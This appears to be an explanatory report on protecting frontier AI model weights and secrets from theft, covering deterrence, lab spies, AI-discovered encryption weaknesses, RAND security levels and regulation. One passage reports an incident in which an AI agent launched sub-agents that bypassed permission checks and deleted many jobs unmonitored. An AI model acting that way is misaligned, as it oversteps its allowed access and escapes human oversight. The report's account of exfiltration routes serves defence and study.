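A thief with an excellent research model would still have to put its results to use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this limits AI's effects on society more than the models' abilities do. An army that acquires a better model still has to retrain its officers, rewrite its procedures and learn when to trust the model's answers. If this takes years, a lead of a few months makes little difference to military or economic power, so losing that lead to a thief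 matters less.

This argument is strongest for factories, hospitals and armies. It is weaker for hacking, where a small team can do great damage with one copy of a model without reorganising anything. It may also be weaker for AI research, because a laboratory can use a new model as soon as it is ready. Kapoor and colleagues do not dismiss that possibility, and their new research organisation plans to gather evidence on whether AI can keep improving itself.

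### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) treat theft by terrorists and rivalry between great powers as separate problems. They argue that all states, including China, have an interest in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists. They propose three measures modelled on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, protect the weights of the most capable models, and require safeguards on the models that people can use.

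"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a form of deterrence between great powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks that disrupt training and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because each state would know this, none would try to race ahead alone. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

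One objection is that states may not know when to act. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, and a breakthrough in training methods may look from outside like ordinary work. A government would need good intelligence from inside its rival's laboratories. Security strong enough to keep out spies might therefore make that government more nervous and more likely to attack on suspicion alone.

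Sabotage may also fail, as it does in *AI 2027* when China isolates its data centre. Many precautions against theft also protect against sabotage, so MAIM becomes less credible as security improves. Bombing the data centre might work, but it could start a war between nuclear powers.

Theft makes sabotage even less useful, because destroying a data centre removes computing power but not copies of the weights held elsewhere. But a theft that narrows the gap might make the weaker state less afraid and so less likely to attack. In the story, China considers action against Taiwan because it expects the gap to grow.

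Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more persuasive about terrorists than about great powers. Washington and Beijing would both benefit from protecting model weights from terrorists, and each could do so without trusting the other. MAIM, their proposal for deterrence between great powers, requires the two governments to agree, at least tacitly, on what counts as a dangerous lead and to leave their most valuable data centres open to attack.

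### Spies in the laboratories, and China's own secrets

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said in a podcast interview in autumn 2026 that he was 90 per cent confident China already had spies at both companies. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he said colleagues discussed the subject, sometimes as a joke, but he named no suspects and said he did not want a witch-hunt. World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* points out that he offered no evidence.

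Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim "really irresponsible", according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. An accusation without names or evidence can cast suspicion on many innocent people. According to figures from the think tank MacroPolo, cited by Antena 3, researchers from China make up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States, slightly more than Americans do.

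Coxon's figure is plausible as a guess. Suppose 1,000 employees can see a company's important secrets and each has the same independent chance, p, of working for China. The probability of at least one spy is then:

1 − (1 − p)^1000

The probability of at least one spy reaches 90 per cent when p is about 0.23 per cent, or one employee in 430. Dean assumed 0.5 per cent, which he considered roughly consistent with the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. At that rate the probability is above 99 per cent. But nobody outside the intelligence services knows the real rate at AI companies. A spy who can see only a small part of the research may also do little damage.

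Coxon wants companies to check their employees' backgrounds. He expects they will probably end up banning Chinese citizens, which he regrets. American laboratories would then lose many of their best researchers, some of whom might take their knowledge to Chinese companies. A ban would also miss spies of other nationalities. In *AI 2027*, the last spy at OpenBrain is not a Chinese national and keeps passing secrets to Beijing after the company introduces security clearances.

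China protects its own technology too. In August 2020 its government began requiring companies to get a licence before exporting several AI technologies, including speech synthesis and systems that recommend content based on users' data. This gave the government a say in whether the Chinese company ByteDance could sell its video app TikTok with the recommendation algorithm.

Beijing imposed its export controls without any known theft of American weights, which suggests that it already thinks some of its technology is worth protecting. Dean had expected Chinese developers to keep few secrets until they had stolen such weights and nearly caught up. Export controls restrict lawful sales and transfers but do little to stop a spy. As long as China's best developers publish their weights, a foreign thief would have more reason to steal their training methods than their finished models.

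### Slow down, harden or involve the government

People who agree that American laboratories are easy to steal from disagree about what to do. Coxon thinks the United States should slow down. He believes much of China's progress comes from copying, so China would have less to copy if American companies advanced more slowly. He also wants an international agreement on how developers divide their resources between safety research and making models more capable.

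If the United States slowed down alone, the strategy would work only if China depended heavily on American advances, but distillation seems to save Chinese developers only weeks or months on some models. American companies that stopped for a year would probably lose most of their lead, even if nobody stole anything.

Many supporters of a slowdown therefore want both countries to take part. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. The same month, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published a plan called *AI 2040*. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

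Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the two governments could agree on terms. The AI 2040 plan gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would appeal to Beijing but probably be unacceptable to Washington. An agreement that kept America's advantage would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. Weak security makes agreement harder, because a government that suspects its rival of stealing models has little reason to believe the rival's promises.

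Others would improve security while continuing to build better models. Anthropic argues that democracies should lead because the political systems in which companies first build the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use. Some American officials put even more weight on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Lawfare, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* observes that faster development without better protection against spies only gives them more to steal.

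Dean estimates that a company that can already stop criminal gangs would need about 12 months, with the government's full support, to protect its weights from the most capable states. China is perhaps four to six months behind. The company could therefore lose its lead if it stopped work until its security was ready, but if it carried on, about a year's worth of new models would be exposed to theft.

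Better security would also make it easier to slow AI development later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that the United States might not need an agreement with China if export controls on chips and very strong protection of weights preserved its lead. It could then, at least for a while, regulate its own companies without fear that someone else would build the same systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and that the safety rules now under discussion would reduce that advantage by only 1 or 2 per cent. A theft of weights could reduce the American lead by far more, so security deserves priority whether a government wants to race or to slow down.

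Companies probably can't provide that security alone. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what would do most to protect AI systems. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage first. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services, but it can't sell this kind of deterrence, because only governments can threaten sanctions or retaliation. IFP recommends that the military, the intelligence agencies and other public bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

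Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, wants the US government to take offensive action. Retaliation could discourage China from stealing a model, but it cannot recover one that China already has. In *AI 2027*, retaliation also raises the risk of war.

Government control also has drawbacks inside the laboratories. In the story, security clearances lead OpenBrain to sideline or dismiss some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they might become whistleblowers. The public learns about Agent-4's apparent disloyalty only because one of the remaining employees leaks a memo to the press.

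## Unpublished discoveries about encryption

By late 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while they were testing unreleased models. They told the government and kept their mathematical methods secret. American intelligence officials feared that China might steal such a method from an AI company. A thief could do so without accessing a model, and most of the victims would have no connection to the company.

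### What public-key encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two strangers cannot safely send each other a secret key over a network that others may be watching. Public-key encryption solves this problem by giving each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which only they hold and which is needed to decrypt it.

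RSA, one of the oldest such methods, builds both keys from a pair of prime numbers. Suppose the owner picks 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3. To send the message 7, the sender raises it to the power 3, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder:

7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13, so the encrypted message is 13.

The owner raises 13 to the power 27, divides by 55 and gets back the remainder 7. The owner chose 27 as the private number because 3 × 27 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Anyone who can split 55 into its primes, 5 and 11, can work out 27 and read the message. Real keys commonly use a product of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, which no published method can split on existing computers. As TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* explains, a fast way of splitting large numbers would let attackers work out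 private keys from public ones. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common method, relies on a different problem and needs shorter keys.

A private key can also sign a file, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Browsers use signatures to confirm that a bank's website is genuine, and computers use them to confirm that an update came from the software's maker. Someone who broke the method could read private traffic and also pass off malware as an official update.

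### The warning of 2 December

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks, beginning in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the Financial Times described a narrower request that the companies leave such research to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. It is unclear whether all of the companies complied.

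On 2 December the NSA told the operators of military and intelligence systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some systems in current use, and called the threat significant. The NSA also said, in a separate statement with the White House's cyber office and the cyber-security agency CISA, that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". These statements can both be true if an attack is still too expensive or incomplete, because replacing encryption takes years and the work may need to start before an attack is practical. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that evening, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

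Several news reports linked the warning to papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier. The papers describe how a future quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, might attack two of the newer encryption standards. The method beats existing ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. An American official said the NSA was concerned about a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

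OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some existing encryption. The newer standards do not share these weaknesses, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected systems, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has called the discovery new and valid, but outsiders cannot judge how serious it is.

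### Recording now and reading later

Spies can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until they can read it, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". American agencies warned about this in the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), with quantum computers in mind. In December 2026 the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting such data. A new mathematical method for breaking the encryption would serve them as well as a quantum computer.

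A recorded message is at risk if:

year sent + years it must stay secret > year an attack becomes practical

Suppose that in 2026 a clinic sends a medical record that should stay private for 30 years. If an attack on the encryption becomes practical in 2032, a spy who recorded the transfer can read the record 24 years too early. New encryption in 2027 would protect later transfers but not the recording.

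Some traffic already has better protection. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that by October 2025 newer encryption covered most of the web traffic sent through its network by people, not automated programs. The share was just over 35 per cent in March 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Conventional cryptography is under threat* (2025). These figures concern the secrecy of traffic, not the signatures that prove who sent it.

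### Replacing the old methods

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that even quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. Organisations were already adopting it to guard against quantum computers, and it also protects against the AI companies' findings.

An organisation first has to find where it uses encryption, which may include websites, wireless networks, identity cards and the software inside machines. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes the next steps. The organisation moves its servers to version 1.3 of TLS, the system that secures web connections, often by changing settings. The servers can then combine a conventional method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. The organisation also has to get new digital certificates and re-sign its software. It isolates and monitors whatever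 it cannot upgrade.

Equipment with a built-in signature check is the hardest to change. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that some of it may need new hardware. The US government has estimated that its own transition will cost $7.1 billion, excluding national security systems.

| Organisation | Planned date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
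| Google | 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030, brought forward from 2035 |
| Large British organisations | Plan by 2028, completion by 2035 |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new American national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. The British dates come from Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

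The new methods may not stay secure either. After its own papers, Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident over the long run in the mathematics of the two standards. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, sees "no obvious replacement" if their whole family of methods proved insecure, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The NSA therefore wants systems whose owners can swap one method for another without rebuilding everything. Combining old and new methods also helps, but less if an AI discovery has already broken the old method.

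### What a thief would gain

A finding of this kind is short enough that limits on large data transfers would not stop its theft. A thief would still want to know how complete the finding is, because turning a proof that an attack exists into a program that carries it out can take much more work.

The thief may also need a great deal of computing power. In September an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA key, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. By the standard formula for the best published method, a 2,048-bit key takes roughly 35 billion times as much work:

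10 days × 35 billion ≈ 1 billion years on the same machines

A secret shortcut would have to remove nearly all of that work before even a large state could use it. The undisclosed weaknesses may not involve RSA, but the companies' remark about needing enough computing power suggests that a small criminal group could not exploit them soon.

A state would probably gain the most from a stolen method of breaking encryption. Intelligence agencies have stores of recorded traffic to decrypt, large data centres, and good reasons to keep quiet about the method, as Buckeye apparently did about the NSA's tools. Criminals would gain more from forging signatures than from reading old traffic. The developer relies on the same encryption as everyone else, but its losses would be small compared with those of banks, hospitals and governments. The thief could also sell the method, and a buyer could publish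 it.

Defenders can make the finding useless against each system they upgrade. If M is the date on which a target finishes replacing its vulnerable encryption, the thief's head start against that target is:

head start = max(0, min(E, M) − W)

Suppose a state stole the method in December 2026, needed a year to build a working attack, and would never have found the weakness by itself. It would gain nothing against OpenAI's upgraded systems. It would have three years to attack a federal agency that finished upgrading in December 2030, and eight years to attack a British organisation that finished in December 2035. If the state would have found the weakness anyway by December 2028, the theft would give it only one extra year against either organisation. Both would remain vulnerable until they finished upgrading, with or without a theft.

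For recorded traffic M makes no difference, because nobody can upgrade a copy on a spy's disk.

English hospitals struggled to install even one free update against EternalBlue. Replacing encryption involves many updates and some new machines, so the later dates in the table may slip.

### Secrecy or disclosure

Google DeepMind disclosed in November 2026 that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys, which current standards no longer allow. One makes signatures easier to forge in some circumstances, and the other reduces the work needed to attack many keys together. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, says that researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria took part, and that the weaknesses do not threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more. Publication was fairly safe because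 organisations should already have retired the shorter keys. Anyone who had stolen the work earlier could have used it only against organisations that still relied on them.

The December findings affect encryption that people still rely on, so publishing the methods could have shown attackers how to attack it years before most organisations were ready. Keeping the methods secret protects people only until someone else discovers them. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered them separately, which suggests that a third laboratory could too.

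Cryptographers have rediscovered methods that others had kept secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a version of RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT invented the method independently in 1977. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics rediscovered and published it about 16 years later.

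AI will probably shorten these intervals, because a laboratory with a strong enough model can search for weaknesses without waiting for a rare expert. Both companies used unreleased models, so rivals may need time to catch up. A year of secrecy would be long enough for the companies to finish their own upgrades, but the federal government would need about four years.

The American government and the companies announced that weaknesses exist and told everyone how to respond, but withheld the methods. This works better for encryption than for most software, because a Firefox fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, while a general move to post-quantum encryption reveals little about what is wrong with the older kinds.

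Although the discovery is unpublished, rivals now know that a search is likely to succeed and that they should look outside the post-quantum standards. Specific repairs can narrow the search further. According to thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic-curve method. More people also know about the discovery now. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been "briefed on something", and every briefing gives a spy another person to approach. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that the AI companies' discoveries may be vulnerable to theft, since hackers have already broken into such companies.

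Withholding discoveries about encryption also causes problems. At the end of November Elon Musk helped spread a rumour online that a laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's cyber-security agency looked into it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the laboratories' silence for what he called "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. Without details, a hospital or bank also has trouble deciding which of its systems to replace first.

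The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and these roles conflict here as they did over EternalBlue. This time it warned the public sooner than the companies expected, but the weaknesses the companies reported may also help it read other countries' messages until those countries upgrade. If the NSA received the full methods, a thief could also steal them from there.

The requested pause in research would leave less for China to steal, but OpenAI and Anthropic argue that they need to know what a model can do to encryption before they release it. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the companies appear to be continuing their tests. They have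 restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

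## How AI companies guard their models, and how well

Restricting access to a model or a discovery helps only if the company can keep intruders out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out the most widely used scale for measuring this, which has five security levels for model weights. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third level.

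### RAND's attackers and their routes

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND later reused these classes for algorithmic insights. The fourth class covers standard operations, which the leading countries can each carry out more than 100 times a year, and the fifth covers the handful of operations that matter most to them, so the same state can appear in both.

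The researchers then listed 38 routes by which these attackers might reach the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access, for example through a flaw in its encryption
- going around the main defences, for example by finding a less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
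- reaching isolated networks, tapping lines or picking up signals that leak from equipment
- physical entry, from a planted device to a military takeover
- compromising a supplier
- bribing, blackmailing or planting staff

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it against an average technology company. Any score above 1 meant a system built to withstand that class needed a defence against that route. Eight routes scored 1 for the first three classes but higher for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered them.

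Strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. A company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen from a forgotten copy. Some attack tools are also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
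| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, regular software updates, records of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few authorised staff, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
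| SL4 | States in standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Completely isolated storage, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about almost everything at the top. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

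RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that a company's weights are much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use state power against it.

SL3 is a more practical goal. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it down into 262 controls against 31 of the more feasible attack routes, and estimates that a company could introduce the controls in 6 to 12 months.

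### A standard for the top level

SL5 would take much longer, because some of its requirements affect how companies construct buildings and design chips. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of those requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, and they thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, for contributions. The group wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

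Strict isolation is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research completely. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make isolation easier to accept. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so there is little time to prepare.

Under the draft, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the machines that train, run or study the protected models. An enclave would run only code that had passed testing and carried a valid digital signature, and nobody could write programs there interactively. Models could still design experiments and run them in confined areas elsewhere on the isolated network, where code would not need a full human review first.

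The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. People would enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. At least two fully vetted people would have to be present at all times, and nobody could bring in a wireless device. Computers emit faint radio signals that a spy can use to reconstruct data. The racks in an enclave would therefore need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. A company cannot easily add all this to a finished data centre.

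Developing more secure chips also takes years. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or opens the chip itself. Designers have to build in these features before manufacturing begins, so AI companies need to negotiate with chip makers early. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

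The third slow task is staffing. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. For people in the top two, vetting would include interviews with referees and a long questionnaire modelled on the American government's form for security clearances. The company would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months. But the company has no access to intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a top-priority state operation.

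They leave other problems open. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data designed to corrupt a model. It is also uncertain whether any encryption equipment can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states. If none can, developers would have to carry large files between sites on encrypted disks, and they might be unable to train one model across several data centres. The 2028 or 2029 target therefore depends partly on research results that nobody can schedule.

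### What each protection stops

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the simplest protection. In the talk *Security*, the SL5 standard's lead author said developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. An attacker can steal a laptop from a hotel room or infect it through a home network. Keeping every copy on a few monitored servers prevents those attacks, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who reaches the servers.

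Reducing the number of people with access protects against spies and also against hackers who steal an employee's login. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people at most had access. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. On Dean's assumption that 0.5 per cent of staff are spies, a group of 1,000 people with access almost certainly includes one. Among 30 people, the chance of at least one spy is:

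1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 14 per cent

If every sensitive action needs two people, a spy also needs an accomplice. The chance of at least two spies among the 30 people is about 1 per cent. The real figures would be higher, because a foreign agency that learned who the 30 were would focus on recruiting or blackmailing them. But the company could watch 30 people far more closely than 1,000.

Even a trusted employee rarely needs the whole file, because an engineer can send questions to a model, or adjust it through a program with limited functions, without being able to download it. This explains some of the disagreement over how many people have access, since only a few of the many people who can work with a model can copy it.

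Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use. Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but the computer has to decrypt the file to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can then read the weights from memory. With confidential computing, the chip receives the key only after it proves its identity and shows that it is running approved software. It then decrypts the weights in an area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. This would help most against a hacked server or a dishonest technician at a cloud company. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, though in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use.

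One gap is that an attacker may be able to combine several permitted operations to reveal the weights. Approving each program separately would not prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues suggest running only larger blocks of code whose combined effect the developer has checked, though this would make the software harder to write.

Supplier checks address the route by which Mercor, the training-data company, lost its files. A company can inspect equipment for tampering, limit the outside software it uses and require suppliers to meet its own standards. The draft SL5 standard requires links between buildings to use two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw or back door in one does not expose the traffic. Supplier checks cannot rule out that someone altered a chip during manufacture, because an altered chip may pass every ordinary test.

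A limit on outgoing data works even when the other measures have failed and nobody has noticed the intruder. If hardware lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the place where a model runs, stealing a file of 2 terabytes takes:

2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 days

A thief who first compresses the file to a quarter of its size, losing some quality, needs 50 days. If the developer keeps copies at four sites with a separate limit on each, an intruder who controls all four could take a different quarter of the compressed file from each and have all of it in less than two weeks.

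The delay also shortens the thief's lead over open models. Suppose a thief starts on the day a model is released and needs another month after the theft to get it running. If the theft takes 200 days, the thief would finish after open models had caught up, even in hacking. If it takes 50 days, the thief would gain almost nothing in general ability but would still be about four months ahead in hacking. If the model is unreleased, even a thief who needs 200 days might finish before open models catch up.

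The experts argued heatedly about these limits, with some considering them extremely useful and cheap and others thinking they would fail or do serious harm to legitimate work. Their usefulness depends largely on how the developer uses the model. Ten gigabytes is well over a billion words, which is plenty for a research team. But a public service that sends out a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends 4 terabytes. That is twice the size of the stolen file in the example, so an intruder could hide the weights in the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output the developer needs to send.

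None of this does much for a secret that fits in a short conversation, which is why RAND has separate levels for algorithmic insights.

### Where the companies stand

The Financial Times attributed its December report to two people familiar with the security assessments. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The assessments do not seem to be public. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

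Anthropic's own account is close to this rating. Its August 2026 risk report covers events up to 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document, explains that the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or governments that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

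RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders could by itself put the company below that level. The size of the gap depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider. If the term includes people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, it could cover many people who do not work for Anthropic.

The company also expects theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding data centres, run by providers whose security varies. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison as the company checks customers more carefully and makes distillation less useful.

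Anthropic's risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, and hourly login checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. The company withheld caveats about six of them from the public version, and outsiders do not know which six. The list is therefore evidence that the controls exist, but poor evidence of how well they work.

An incident in the same report shows some of the gaps. An employee set an AI agent to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and staff discovered them only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes it was an accident but has no record that could confirm this. A spy who only copied files might have gone unnoticed.

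Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April. The company reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights, set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also paused most new product features until the teams met set targets.

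Anthropic went further at the end of November and postponed the first phase of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, has built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and is replacing some outside software with its own. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, though that figure doesn't indicate how many remain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

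Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay is roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. That makes the delay a more convincing sign of seriousness than a promise would be. The delay may also have made the Financial Times' rating partly out of date, depending on when the assessors did their work.

OpenAI has disclosed less. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that the company told the Financial Times that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for matching safety measures to a model's abilities, OpenAI promised stronger security for models it rates "High". If a model reached "Critical", the top rating, OpenAI would halt further development until it had defined adequate protections. But it did not tie these promises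 to RAND's levels, and it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework. As revised in 2025, the framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. This plan is clearer than OpenAI's, but its highest recommendation is one level below what the SL5 Task Force considers necessary for the same kind of model. Google also argues that one company's precautions are worth much less if its competitors do not adopt them.

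Anthropic similarly distinguishes what it will do alone from what everyone should do. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, it recommends that the whole industry adopt SL4 for the most capable models and protect them against insiders up to and including the chief executive, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if safety requires SL4, then by Anthropic's own reasoning anything less from Anthropic is insufficient. Anthropic could answer that a company that paid for SL4 alone might fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic has not reached the level of security it recommends, and it says no one else has either.

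### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

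SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company could openly aim for SL2 and still comply. The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign state secretly copied a model, the developer might have nothing to report under this law until someone was hurt. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

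The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also keep a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt those weights and test their defences.

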